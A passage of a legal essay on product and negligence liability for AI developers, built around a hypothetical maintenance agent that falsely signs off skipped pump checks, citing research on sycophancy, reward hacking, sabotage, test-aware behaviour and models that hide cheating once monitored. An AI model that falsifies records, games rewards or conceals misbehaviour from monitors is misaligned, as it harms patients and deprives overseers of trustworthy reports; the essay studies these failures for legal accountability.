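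A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.7, while users' ratings average 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the honest answer scores 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 and the flattering one scores 0.76, so training favours honesty. If they make up 50%, the honest answer scores 0.75 and the flattering one 0.80. Training favours flattery once the ratings make up more than about 43% of the reward. Someone has to choose that percentage, and the choice can lead to flattery even if nobody writes an instruction to flatter the user.

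This is good evidence for the patient's second and third premises, since OpenAI chose the signals and traced the disposition to them. The repair also supports these premises. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It described the older version as more balanced, so the cause was probably something the update had changed.

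OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment in which it retrained the model with one change left out at a time, so nobody outside the company knows how much the ratings contributed. Sycophancy also existed before the update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had already found it in five AI assistants. Neither point rules out a design claim. Changes that are safe separately can be dangerous together, as two drugs can be when combined in one pill, and under California's instruction a claimant has to show only that the design was a substantial factor in the harm.

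The episode is of limited use to the families suing OpenAI. The Raines' son died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, and Soelberg killed his mother more than three months after OpenAI withdrew it. The families' lawyers can cite the update to show that rewards shape a model's behaviour, but they still have to prove that the versions the Raines' son and Soelberg used were defective.

A company that builds on somebody else's model has a better answer to the second premise than OpenAI would. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, says that developers exercise most of their discretion in the preparatory stages, such as choosing the learning algorithm, its initial settings and some of the data, and that they may reuse other people's choices. If the pump company had bought its base model and the model already had the habit, the company could say that it had chosen only a supplier. That probably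 would not defeat the patient's claim, because product liability applies to everyone in the chain of distribution, as Ramakrishnan explains. The supplier may be liable too. Sharkey argues that the developer of a base model could be liable for it as a defective component.

### Asking a jury about "an alternative design"

Ramakrishnan's objection is about what a jury would have to decide. He imagines a chatbot that validates a user's psychotic delusions. If its system prompt told it to place great weight on pleasing the user, jurors can sensibly consider whether a different prompt would have been safer, because somebody wrote that prompt.

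Now suppose the prompt was not at fault and the problem was a latent propensity, a tendency in the weights that the developer missed because it did not test the model adequately. He is referring to such tendencies when he calls the weights "discovered rather than designed". If the judge tells the jury to consider the cost of "an alternative design", he thinks the jurors will be confused or, at best, will consider only indirectly how much testing the developer should have done. Under a negligence instruction, they would consider that question directly.

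The GPT-4o update fits this account and the patient's premises equally well. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but its other test results looked good and the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI released it and later called this the wrong decision. Someone harmed by that version could complain about the reward or the release, but only the complaint about the reward is naturally about design.

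Some complaints have little to do with the model. In February 2026 a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, killed eight people, and OpenAI now faces 41 lawsuits over the shooting. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that the company's safety system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. According to the claimants, two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police because it concluded that the case did not meet its threshold for doing so, a decision that different model weights would not have changed.

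Ramakrishnan also describes cases in which software and staff share the work. Suppose the pump company's software flags suspicious sign-offs and employees check the flagged ones. How much they need to check depends on how well the software sorts, and the software can be cruder if they check more. Under a negligence claim the jury can judge the whole arrangement, while under a design claim it looks at the software alone.

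His phrase fits pretraining better than it fits the pump agent's failure. The company chose what training would reward, even though it did not choose the resulting weights. A reward for closed jobs is a formula that someone wrote and could have written differently, much like a system prompt. Jurors would have little trouble deciding whether the company should have rewarded completed checks instead. The objection is more persuasive for a trait that emerges from pretraining on much of the internet, because nobody may be able to tell which passages or settings produced it.

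The patient can plead both negligence and design defect, as claimants in many states do. Ramakrishnan doubts this solves the problem, because the same jury hears both claims on the same evidence and courts dislike split results. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that a jury could not find that a Chevrolet Blazer had no design defect and also find that General Motors had designed it negligently. If jurors reject the patient's design claim because the question baffled them, her negligence claim may fail too. Her negligence claim would be safer if it were about testing or monitoring, because a verdict on the design would not obviously decide it.

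She faces another difficulty in states that judge designs by what consumers expect, since she never chose the agent. Ramakrishnan cites *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), in which somebody turned fertiliser into a weapon. The court dismissed the victims' claim because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. A court that reasoned this way would ask what the hospital expected of the agent.

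A claimant can win a case about software on negligence, without relying on design-defect law. The California verdict of March 2026 against the companies behind Instagram and YouTube rested on negligence. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) correctly describes that verdict, and one in New Mexico the same month, as finding social media companies liable for harm to minors. But lawyers who cite the California verdict to support a design-defect claim against an AI developer are citing a case that the claimant won on negligence.

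### Judging the product or the work behind it

Choi more broadly criticizes lawyers who treat AI as a manufactured product for evaluating it as a discrete object while "minimizing the human processes" behind it. He accepts that this shortcut works when causes are easy to understand. A juror can see that a food slicer lacks an interlock, but she would learn nothing from looking at the pump agent's weights. The process of making the agent is much easier to follow. Choi builds on David Lehr and Paul Ohm's argument that a black-box algorithm need not have a black-box workflow, since developers can explain how they picked their data, settings and tests.

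Sharkey replies that product liability does not exclude any of this. Manufacturing defects often come from human errors in production, and a claimant could support a products claim by citing how the developer chose settings, cleaned the data or tested the model. She also quotes Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky, who see an advantage in judging the product rather than the maker's practices, because the standard is then forward-looking and does not defer to convention. The pump company could not defend a dangerous agent merely by showing that its rivals also do little testing.

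Ramakrishnan calls Sharkey's point "true enough" but thinks the product frame will sometimes distort the significance of a developer's choices. In the pump case, for example, suppose the company never ran a test in which a technician was late. Sharkey is right that the jury could hear about this on a design claim, but it would count only to the extent that it helped show the company could have built a safer agent. In a negligence claim, it might be the patient's whole case. If proper tests would have led the company to postpone the release rather than change the agent, her design claim could fail even though the testing was careless.

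Choi's proposals are better for the patient than his criticism suggests. He thinks strict liability suits AI best in the near term, partly because society does not yet depend on AI. Later, he would have courts apply the professional malpractice standard to matters on which experts cannot agree. Under that standard, a jury considers only whether the developer departed from customary practice, so the patient would have a weak case if most developers rewarded their agents for closed jobs.

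### Goals that nobody predicted

Section 2(b) covers only foreseeable risks, so the pump company might argue that it excludes a goal nobody predicted. Whether that argument succeeds depends largely on how specifically the court describes the risk, because hardly any learned disposition is foreseeable in detail, while all of them are foreseeable if "it may do something harmful" is enough. Courts in tort cases generally ask whether the defendant could foresee the type of harm, not the exact sequence of events. No one at the company foresaw that the agent would sign off undone checks when a technician was late and a job was nearly overdue. But anyone who knew that the agent was rewarded for closing jobs could foresee that it might close some without the work being done, so the false sign-offs were foreseeable under the courts' usual approach.

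Under a comment to section 2, the company is also responsible for risks it didn't know about if reasonable testing would have revealed them. The standard is what the relevant manufacturing community knew or should have known. Sharkey adds that the duty continues after the sale. Section 10 of the Restatement requires a seller to warn if it knows, or reasonably should know, that its product poses a substantial risk of harm. Even if nobody could have predicted the first false sign-off, the company would have to issue a warning once hospitals began to report false sign-offs.

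Because the comment refers to a whole community of makers, published research can make a risk foreseeable to a company whose own staff never thought of it. About eighteen months before the GPT-4o update, Sharma, Tong and colleagues published a study of sycophancy which found that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. By April 2025, a developer that trained a model on its users' approval could hardly have called sycophancy unforeseeable. OpenAI did not claim that it was, and acknowledged that it had discussed the risk internally for some time.

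Emergent misalignment is a harder case. Before Betley and colleagues reported it in early 2025, a developer that fine-tuned a model on insecure code had little reason to expect toxic answers to unrelated questions. Somebody harmed by those answers would have struggled to show that the risk was foreseeable, as section 2(b) requires. Foreseeability would be easier to prove against a developer that did the same in 2026.

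A published paper should not make every later failure of the same general type foreseeable. Researchers have described many ways models can go wrong, often in small models under artificial conditions, and no company can guard equally against them all. A paper is better evidence of foreseeability the more closely the training it studied resembles the product's. The *hacktrace* experiments on coding models closely resemble the training of an agent rewarded for closing jobs. The pump company could learn much less from a finding about image classifiers.

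California made a similar argument when it sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The attorney general's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company chose to test dangerous models in an exploitable environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state claims that OpenAI's choices made an attack likely, not that anyone could have predicted the agents' particular plan. It is suing over public nuisance and unfair business practices, so section 2(b) will not govern the case, but the pump patient needs an argument with the same structure.

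Foreseeability may matter less in a California design defect case. Under the state's standard jury instruction, jurors weigh the severity and likelihood of the harm against the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design. The maker's ability to foresee the harm is not a listed factor. Jurors judge feasibility as of the time of manufacture, but the instruction gives no date for judging the likelihood of harm. The patient could therefore argue that jurors should weigh the danger the agent turned out to pose.

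Where foreseeability depends on published knowledge, a company that publishes a new type of failure makes the next instance easier to foresee, including in its own products. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which is worrying because society relies on them to find those risks. Holding companies to what reasonable testing would have revealed reduces their incentive to avoid testing, but does not give them a reason to publish what they find.

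## What a reasonable alternative design means for a learned disposition

In many states, the patient's design claim will depend on whether she can describe a safer design for the pump agent. Someone who loses a finger to a food slicer can point to the missing interlock and say what one costs. The patient has to propose a different way to train the agent, surround it with checks or use it, because its habit of false sign-offs can't be swapped out like a part. She then has to show that her proposal would have worked at a tolerable cost.

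### The elements and who has to prove them

A Texas statute lists the elements of a reasonable alternative design. The alternative must have been economically and technologically feasible when the product left the maker's control, using "existing or reasonably achievable scientific knowledge". It must also have been likely to prevent the claimant's injury, or significantly reduce the risk of it, without substantially impairing the product's usefulness. Section 2(b) of the Third Restatement requires much the same proof but itemises it less.

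Under the official comments to section 2, a claimant can meet this burden without building a prototype. An expert can testify that the maker could practically have adopted a design, even if no manufacturer had ever used it, or the claimant can point to a safer product already on sale. But a design does not qualify if it would have prevented this injury while introducing other dangers at least as serious. This matters for AI because retraining can change behaviour well beyond its target. For example, it could make an agent too reluctant to sign anything, which might keep sound pumps from wards that need them.

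Whether an alternative design was feasible depends on how ambitious a change the patient proposes. She would struggle to show that an agent sold in October should have been trained with a technique that researchers published in November. But rewarding the agent for completed test readings instead of closed jobs would have required no new research.

California puts most of the burden of proof on the maker. Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on uneven ground when its load of lumber shifted. He jumped off and falling timber hit him. He argued, among other things, that the loader needed outriggers to steady it. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's Supreme Court held that once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court reasoned that makers hold most of the evidence about what other designs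 would have cost. Jury instruction 1204, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, follows that ruling. The claimant therefore does not have to prove that a safer design was feasible or affordable.

The two rules give different results when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose experts disagree about whether retraining would have removed the pump agent's habit, and the jury finds them equally credible. Under the Restatement, the patient loses because she has not proved her alternative. In California, she can win because the company has not proved that its design was worth the risk. Such ties are likely in AI cases because often only the developer can run the experiment that would resolve them.

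### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal claim against AI developers and settle much of the argument about classification. It defines an AI system's design to include "the usual result" of the process that produced it, "including unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". Training, testing, fine-tuning and the choice of training data also count as design. The pump agent's habit would therefore count as design even though nobody wanted it. So would a latent tendency that the company missed because it tested too little, the case that Ramakrishnan thinks the ordinary design instruction handles badly.

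The word "usual" could cause disputes. If most training runs on the company's recipe produce the habit, it is the usual result. If only two in ten do, the company could argue it sold an unusual model, although the patient could reply that the other parts of the definition still cover the model's training and testing.

The bill copies the Restatement's rule on alternative design almost word for word and puts the burden of proof on the claimant. She does not have to meet this requirement if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill does not expressly define, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out. A separate provision makes developers strictly liable for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", whatever care they took, and does not mention an alternative design. The patient would naturally sue under that provision.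 The company would answer that her complaint is about design, so she must still meet the alternative design requirement. The bill's wording allows either reading.

The bill, whose long title is *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products*, would leave stronger state protections in place. It would also apply to lawsuits filed after enactment, even if the injury came earlier. The last action listed on BillTrack50 is its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced. It will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it before ending in January 2027.

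Two newer bills described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) are narrower. They would let people sue over hacking by AI agents, but neither would help a patient hurt by a false maintenance record. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, one of them would make developers liable for omitting reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack.

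### Changing the training

The patient has four broad kinds of alternative to choose from, and each needs different evidence.

| Alternative | What it means for the pump agent | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| A different training recipe | Reward completed test readings instead of closed jobs | Several agents trained on the new recipe, each tested on many late jobs |
| Further training of the finished model | Add practice on late jobs, with a penalty for signing early | Tests on jobs unlike the practice ones, which the agent cannot tell from real work |
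| Safeguards around the model | Software refuses any sign-off that lacks a reading sent by the pump | Trials in which the unchanged agent attempts false sign-offs |
| Narrower deployment | The agent prepares the entry and a technician signs it | Error rates and staff time at hospitals that use it this way |

A different training recipe addresses the cause most directly. In *hacktrace*, changing one coefficient made most of the coding models honest, but two of the ten still learned to hack. An expert would therefore want to test both the recipe and the particular agent the company would have sold.

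Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried several remedies in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour got worse in other ways. When the researchers had it work on software for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

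Preventing the model from cheating in training also prevented the wider misalignment. Inoculation prompting, which adds to the training instructions a statement that cheating is acceptable, reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model cheated on more than 99% of the training tasks.

A jury in the pump case could easily misread that result. The cheating concerned Anthropic mainly because it led to something worse, but a false sign-off endangers the patient directly. A measure that protects against sabotage helps her only if it also stops the false entries. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what she needs. It found that models instructed to misbehave in training could misbehave less once the instruction was removed. Her expert would still have to show the same effect for false sign-offs.

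Repeating the original training is expensive, so developers often try to correct a finished model with more training. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) studied this approach. Bronson Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained two OpenAI models to reason about written rules against covert conduct before acting. Covert conduct included secretly breaking instructions and deliberately underperforming on tests. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations, covering more than 180 scenarios, that were quite unlike the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

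The pump company already has a written rule against false sign-offs, so training the agent to consult that rule is an obvious candidate for an alternative design. Finding such corrections may also get cheaper. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues studied automated AI researchers that worked on mitigating ten model failures. If software can do this reliably, it will be harder for a developer to claim that searching for a remedy would have cost too much.

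### Training that hides a disposition

A fall in the measured rate can mean that the disposition has gone, or that the model no longer shows it under conditions like those of the test. Schoen and colleagues found that their models' written reasoning often mentioned that a scenario might be a test. When the researchers manipulated this awareness, covert actions were rarer with it than without it. They therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the evaluations. They also tried the remedy on a model they had trained to pursue a hidden goal. It mostly stopped pursuing the goal, but further probing still brought out misbehaviour.

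MacDiarmid and colleagues found a simpler version of the problem when they gave their model ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts. The model then behaved well in chat-style tests but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. The pump company could, in good faith, train its agent on conversations about honest record-keeping, test it with similar conversations and get excellent answers, while the agent kept signing off skipped checks in the maintenance queue.

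Training against a warning sign can also remove the sign without fixing the problem. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. If the pump company did the same, its monitor would no longer detect anything, though the agent would be as dangerous as before.

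None of this requires the agent to plan to deceive anybody. If every simulated job in the retraining had a record number starting with 9, the agent could learn to wait on those jobs and sign off the rest as usual. A shadow trial would give better evidence. The retrained agent would work through a hospital's real queue without the power to submit anything, and staff would compare its proposed sign-offs with what the technicians did. A shadow trial can still miss a rare trigger, but it is more persuasive than a larger number of simulated jobs because it tests the agent on the work it will do.

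### Safeguards and narrower uses

The patient does not have to prove that anyone could have removed the disposition. If the record system blocked sign-off until the pump had sent a completed test reading, the agent's habit might do little harm. This is the closest equivalent to the slicer's interlock. Jurors could understand it without hearing about model weights, and an engineer could test it by having the unmodified agent attempt thousands of false entries. The reading would have to come directly from the pump, because an agent that can type a reading into the record might learn to do that instead. Older pumps that can't transmit readings would need replacing or a manual check, and the comparison should include that cost.

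Narrower deployment is nearly always feasible, but it gives up more of what the hospital paid for. The company might also argue that an agent which cannot sign off checks is a different product, and courts are wary of alternatives that change what a product is for. In *Linegar v. Armour of America* (1990), a federal appeals court ruled against the widow of a Missouri trooper whose bullet-resistant vest had left his sides exposed. The maker sold vests with more coverage, but the one he wore was lighter and allowed freer movement, and the court thought buyers were entitled to make that trade.

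The pump agent manages the whole maintenance queue, so it would keep most of its usefulness if it lost only the power to sign for late jobs. The patient would do better to propose this limited change than to argue that no machine should sign off a safety check. She can also point out that, unlike a police force choosing its own vests, a hospital makes the choice for patients who bear much of the risk.

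### Comparing the cost with the injuries avoided

Suppose the agent makes 10 million sign-offs a year. One in 1,000 is false, which gives 10,000 false sign-offs, and one in 1,000 of those injures somebody. At $2 million each, the resulting 10 injuries cost $20 million.

Retraining would cost $5 million and cut the harm by 80%, but because the new agent works more slowly, hospitals would lose another $4 million in the year. Having a person review every sign-off would cut the harm by 95%, at $3 a review.

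| Alternative | Cost in the first year | Injury costs avoided | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | $9 million | $16 million | $7 million gain |
| Human review of every sign-off | $30 million | $19 million | $11 million loss |
| Retraining, with an even chance that its benefit is only apparent | $9 million | $8 million on average | $1 million loss |

On these numbers, only retraining passes the risk-utility test, even though universal review would prevent more injuries. Retraining also fails if there is an even chance that it merely taught the agent to behave in tests, because it needs a 56% chance that the benefit is real to break even (9 divided by 16).

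A company facing that uncertainty would do better to test the retrained agent than to give up on retraining. If a $500,000 shadow trial could show whether the benefit is real, the company could retrain for $5 million, run the trial and release the slower agent only if it passed. The $4 million cost of lost speed would then arise only half the time, so the average total cost would be $7.5 million, against $8 million in avoided injuries. The patient's best alternative design may therefore be retraining combined with a test of whether it worked.

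The result also depends on the period counted, because the $5 million is a one-off cost. If the retrained agent stayed in use for two years, even the uncertain version would pass, with $13 million in costs against an average of $16 million in avoided injuries. A company that replaces its model every few months can fairly object to counting two years, unless the remedy carries over to the next model.

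Knowing what triggers the false sign-offs changes the comparison most. Suppose they all occur when a technician is late, and late jobs are 1% of the total. Reviewing only those 100,000 jobs would cost $300,000 and, if reviewers still caught 95% of the false entries, would avoid $19 million in injuries. This is far better than retraining. Nobody can propose this alternative without knowing that lateness is the trigger, so the company's testing records matter on a design claim.

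Jurors do not usually work through a table like this, and a company that does so in its own files risks punitive damages. In the litigation over the Ford Pinto, which had a vulnerable fuel tank, a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, partly because of evidence that Ford knew of cheap improvements and left them out to save money. The judge reduced the award to $3.5 million.

Jurors also handle uncertainty differently from economists. In a civil case, they decide whether a fact is more likely than not and then treat it as established. If they think there is a 55% chance that retraining works, they can count the full $16 million saving and find for the patient, even though the expected saving ($8.8 million) is slightly less than the cost of retraining.

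### Whether the alternative would have prevented this injury

The patient must also prove that the lack of the safeguard caused her overdose. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for AI developers, argues that causation will often be too hard to prove in such claims. As Ramakrishnan recounts the argument, a claimant might show that a developer was careless because it did too little safety testing. She would still have to show that more testing would have changed the outcome, perhaps because the developer would have withheld the model or added a safeguard. She may be unable to do so because nobody can trace the relevant steps through the model's inner workings.

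Statistics can help her. If retraining prevents 80% of injuries, it would have spared about eight of the ten patients hurt in a year. Nobody can say which eight, but each of the ten can claim an 80% chance of having been among them, which is more likely than not. Courts have accepted similar reasoning in some toxic chemical cases where exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease. Oddly, if retraining prevented only 40% of injuries, each patient would have a 40% chance, and none would recover damages on this evidence alone.

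With software, the parties can test the particular job instead of relying on an average. If the hospital kept the full record of the job, an expert could run the old agent and a retrained one on it 1,000 times each. Suppose the old agent signs falsely in 300 runs and the retrained agent in 15. The useful figure is the share of false sign-offs that retraining removes, which is 285 out of 300, or 95%. Showing that the retrained agent usually waits isn't enough, because the old agent also waits in 700 runs. For another job the counts might be 300 and 280. Retraining would then remove only about 7% of the false sign-offs, and that patient's claim would probably fail even though retraining prevents most injuries overall.

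Such a replay requires a retrained agent, which the company may have to produce, and a faithful copy of the hospital's software as it was that day. The replay could also look like a test to the agent. But nobody can rerun a patient's exposure to a chemical, so in this respect the pump patient may be in a better position than many claimants whom courts have already helped.

Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that courts often relax the proof of causation when the ordinary rules would defeat a whole class of plausible claims. If a company gave no warning, for example, many courts presume that the claimant would have heeded one. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital's mistake led a woman to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain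 kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a court may find that the negligence caused it. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard. California's Supreme Court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have witnessed them.

If the pump company never tested the agent on late jobs, its position is like the motel's, because its own failure to test is the reason the best evidence of what a tested agent would have done is missing. Ramakrishnan adds that juries generally decide carelessness and causation in a single verdict, so a judge can accept weaker evidence of one when the evidence of the other is strong.

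That answers Weil where the developer was plainly careless. It is less reassuring for a patient whose alternative design barely passes the risk-utility test, since judges have less reason to be lenient with her. California's instruction doesn't remove the difficulty either. Its test is whether the design was a substantial factor in the harm, rather than whether a named alternative would have prevented it, but California courts don't treat something as a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

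### Rivals' products as evidence

A competitor's product can show that a safer design was feasible, and the accident that ended Cruise's robotaxi service in San Francisco illustrates how such evidence might apply to an AI system. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but struck her. The Cruise car's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She reportedly settled with the company in 2024, so no court ruled on the design.

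If the case had gone to trial, her lawyers could have proposed several comparisons. A month after the crash, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said the new version would stay still after a similar crash. The new version was a working alternative design, and its quick arrival suggested that it had been feasible all along. Federal courts generally exclude evidence of a maker's later repairs as proof of a defect, unless the maker disputes that the repair was feasible, but California's courts allow it in strict liability cases.

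A rival's design avoids that restriction, particularly if it was on the road before the accident. Waymo was running driverless cars in the same city at the time. If its cars would have stayed still with a person underneath, Cruise could hardly have argued that such a design was impossible or unaffordable. But the lawyers would have had to prove how a Waymo car would have behaved in the same few seconds, and most of the evidence was in the files and simulators of Waymo, which was not a party to the case.

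The accident also combined two kinds of failure. Engineers had planned for the car to pull over after a minor collision, and they could have planned a different response. The car's misreading of the collision came from its perception and tracking, which in self-driving cars depend heavily on learned models. Cruise could more easily have learned from a rival's better rule than from a rival's better perception, which might depend on years of driving data that Cruise did not have.

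Rival pump agents are easier to compare than cars because an expert with ordinary customer access could give each one the same late jobs. If a competitor's agent cost about the same, did the same work and made a tenth as many false sign-offs, the patient would have strong evidence of a feasible design without explaining how the competitor achieved it. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts examine an AI system's observable characteristics, including its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. This approach would encourage such outside comparisons.

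The comparison has limits, because the competitor might sell only to hospitals with newer pumps, or its agent might leave more jobs unfinished. If every rival rewarded closed jobs and every agent had the habit, the patient could not point to a better product on the market. The company could not win on that ground alone, because under the comments to section 2 a design can be defective even if the whole industry uses it. But the patient would need experts and experiments to show that a safer design was feasible.

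### If no safer design exists

Some dispositions may have no known remedy that leaves the product useful. The Restatement's comments include a narrow exception under which a claimant need not show an alternative if the design is "manifestly unreasonable". Ramakrishnan quotes the comment as concerning products with "low social utility and high degree of danger", and the Restatement's example is an exploding novelty cigar. An agent that helps hospitals keep up with pump maintenance is too useful to fit easily in that category, and courts have seldom applied the exception.

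California's rule is more favorable to her because the company must justify the risk whether or not anyone could have reduced it. Suppose the agent's only benefit is saving hospitals $1 of staff time per sign-off, or $10 million a year. If injuries cost $20 million a year, the company could not show that the benefits outweighed the risks, even if no safer agent was possible. If the agent saved $5 per sign-off, or $50 million a year, the company would probably succeed.

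The decision to sell a model may also be negligent. Weil doubts this, because a plaintiff normally identifies a precaution that the defendant should have taken, and for some emergent behaviour there may be none. Ramakrishnan disagrees, saying that a court can treat the release of a dangerous model as careless in itself. He cites a Pennsylvania decision, *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), under which a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also quotes Lord Reid in the House of Lords, then England's highest court, in a case about a woman hit by a cricket ball. Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk.

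Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead say that they took reasonable precautions. In *Raine*, for example, OpenAI answered that GPT-4o had passed thorough safety testing before release. Ramakrishnan thinks the impossibility defence would invite punitive damages, because the company would in effect be admitting that it released something it could not make safe.

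He is probably right about a model that encourages a child to kill himself. The pump agent is a harder case for him. *Lance* concerns a drug that nobody should take, but the agent could be worth having even with ten injuries a year if it prevented more than it caused. The company would also struggle to prove that its only alternative was to withdraw the agent, since it could have left late jobs for a technician to sign.

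## Liability rules that do not depend on the kind of defect

Some rules would let the patient recover damages without proving that the agent departed from its design or that the company could have built a safer one. Under some of these rules, liability depends on what people could expect of the agent. Others treat the failure itself as evidence of a defect. The strictest proposals would require her to prove only that the agent caused her injury.

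### What consumers expect

Under the comments to section 402A, a product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer with the community's common knowledge would expect. The jury doesn't need the maker's plans or a rival design, so it would not help the pump company to show that it had followed its training recipe. Ramakrishnan calls this arguably the only genuinely strict test for design defects, although he thinks claimants could very often reach the same result with circumstantial evidence of negligence.

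The consumer expectations test suits exploding bottles because everyone knows that a bottle should not explode, but it is harder to apply to technical products. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a driver broke her ankles when a collision tore a wheel loose and pushed the floor of her Camaro into her feet. California's Supreme Court reserved the test for cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience of the product, and held that hers was not one.

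Consumers may have no everyday experience of a new technology to base their expectations on. Few patients know that software signs off pump checks, let alone how often it errs. Jurors who have used chatbots may expect mistakes and regard an occasional false entry as normal. Expectations can also fall as a fault becomes familiar. If such agents had made false entries for years and newspapers had reported them, the company could argue that ordinary consumers knew of the danger, and the industry would benefit from its own poor record.

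The patient's best answer is that she had expectations about the safety record, not the technology. Hospitals signed off checks long before they had agents to do it, and a signature meant that somebody had done the check. Masterman and Viscusi, whom Ramakrishnan cites, propose a version of the test for products about which consumers have clear expectations they could have stated in advance. The expectation that a signed-off check took place would qualify, but the expectation that the agent will sensibly resolve conflicting instructions probably would not.

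A court may still ask only what the hospital expected, as the fertiliser case showed. California has let bystanders sue over defective products since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), but Ramakrishnan notes that users and third parties can want different things from an AI model. A hospital that benefits from a fast queue might tolerate a few false entries that its patients would not.

### The malfunction doctrine

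Under the malfunction doctrine in Section 3 of the Third Restatement, a jury may infer that a product was defective when the maker sold it, without proof of a specific flaw, if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes do not fully explain it. If a nearly new blender shatters while its owner is making a milkshake, she does not have to find out whether the glass was flawed or the design too weak, because the comments expressly state that a plaintiff need not choose between a manufacturing defect and a design defect.

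The overdose alone would not be enough for the pump patient to establish an inference that the agent was defective, because pumps also wear out and nurses sometimes enter the wrong rate. She would start with the log, which shows that the agent signed off a check without a test reading. She would then try to rule out other explanations, such as a technician who lied or a hospital instruction to close every job by the end of the shift. With most products, age weakens the inference, since an old blender, for example, may have been damaged in use. A model's weights do not wear out, so a two-year-old agent supports the inference as well as a new one, unless the hospital has since fine-tuned its copy.

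The company may reply that an agent can make some mistakes without malfunctioning. That is a fair point about a program that reads scans, which may miss a few tumours and still do better than a radiologist. A false sign-off is more like the shattered blender, because the agent had no reading to misjudge. Even so, the jury may not draw the inference, and some courts are reluctant to allow it, as the Texas court was with Ledesma's broken axle.

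Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt a similar rule in negligence. A claimant who showed that a model had plainly malfunctioned would have enough evidence of carelessness to reach the jury. The jury could then find for her without hearing an expert on how the company trained or tested the model. A judge could go further and require the company to prove that it took care. He argues that claimants need this help partly because independent experts are scarce. Many of the people who test advanced models used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them and rely on them for access.

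The traditional rule of *res ipsa loquitur*, which helped Escola, is a poor fit in its older form. It requires that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, and Ramakrishnan thinks control does little to separate careless AI developers from careful ones. He suggests two definitions of a behavioural malfunction, which courts could use separately or together:

- The model behaves much as a human agent might, in a way that would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a human did it, such as a crime or an intentional tort.
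- The model violates a clear or concrete safety expectation held by its user or by third parties.

Whether the pump agent meets the definition based on unlawful conduct depends on which human conduct its own resembles. A technician who knowingly signs for a check he skipped may be committing a crime, while one who signs because he misread a colleague's note is not. The agent's working notes could help to show which case is closer. Its conduct looks like the deliberate falsehood if the notes record that no reading has arrived and it signs anyway, and like the honest mistake if they wrongly record that the technician has finished. The definition based on expectations doesn't require this comparison. It also covers the expectations of third parties, so it doesn't matter that the hospital, not the patient, bought the agent.

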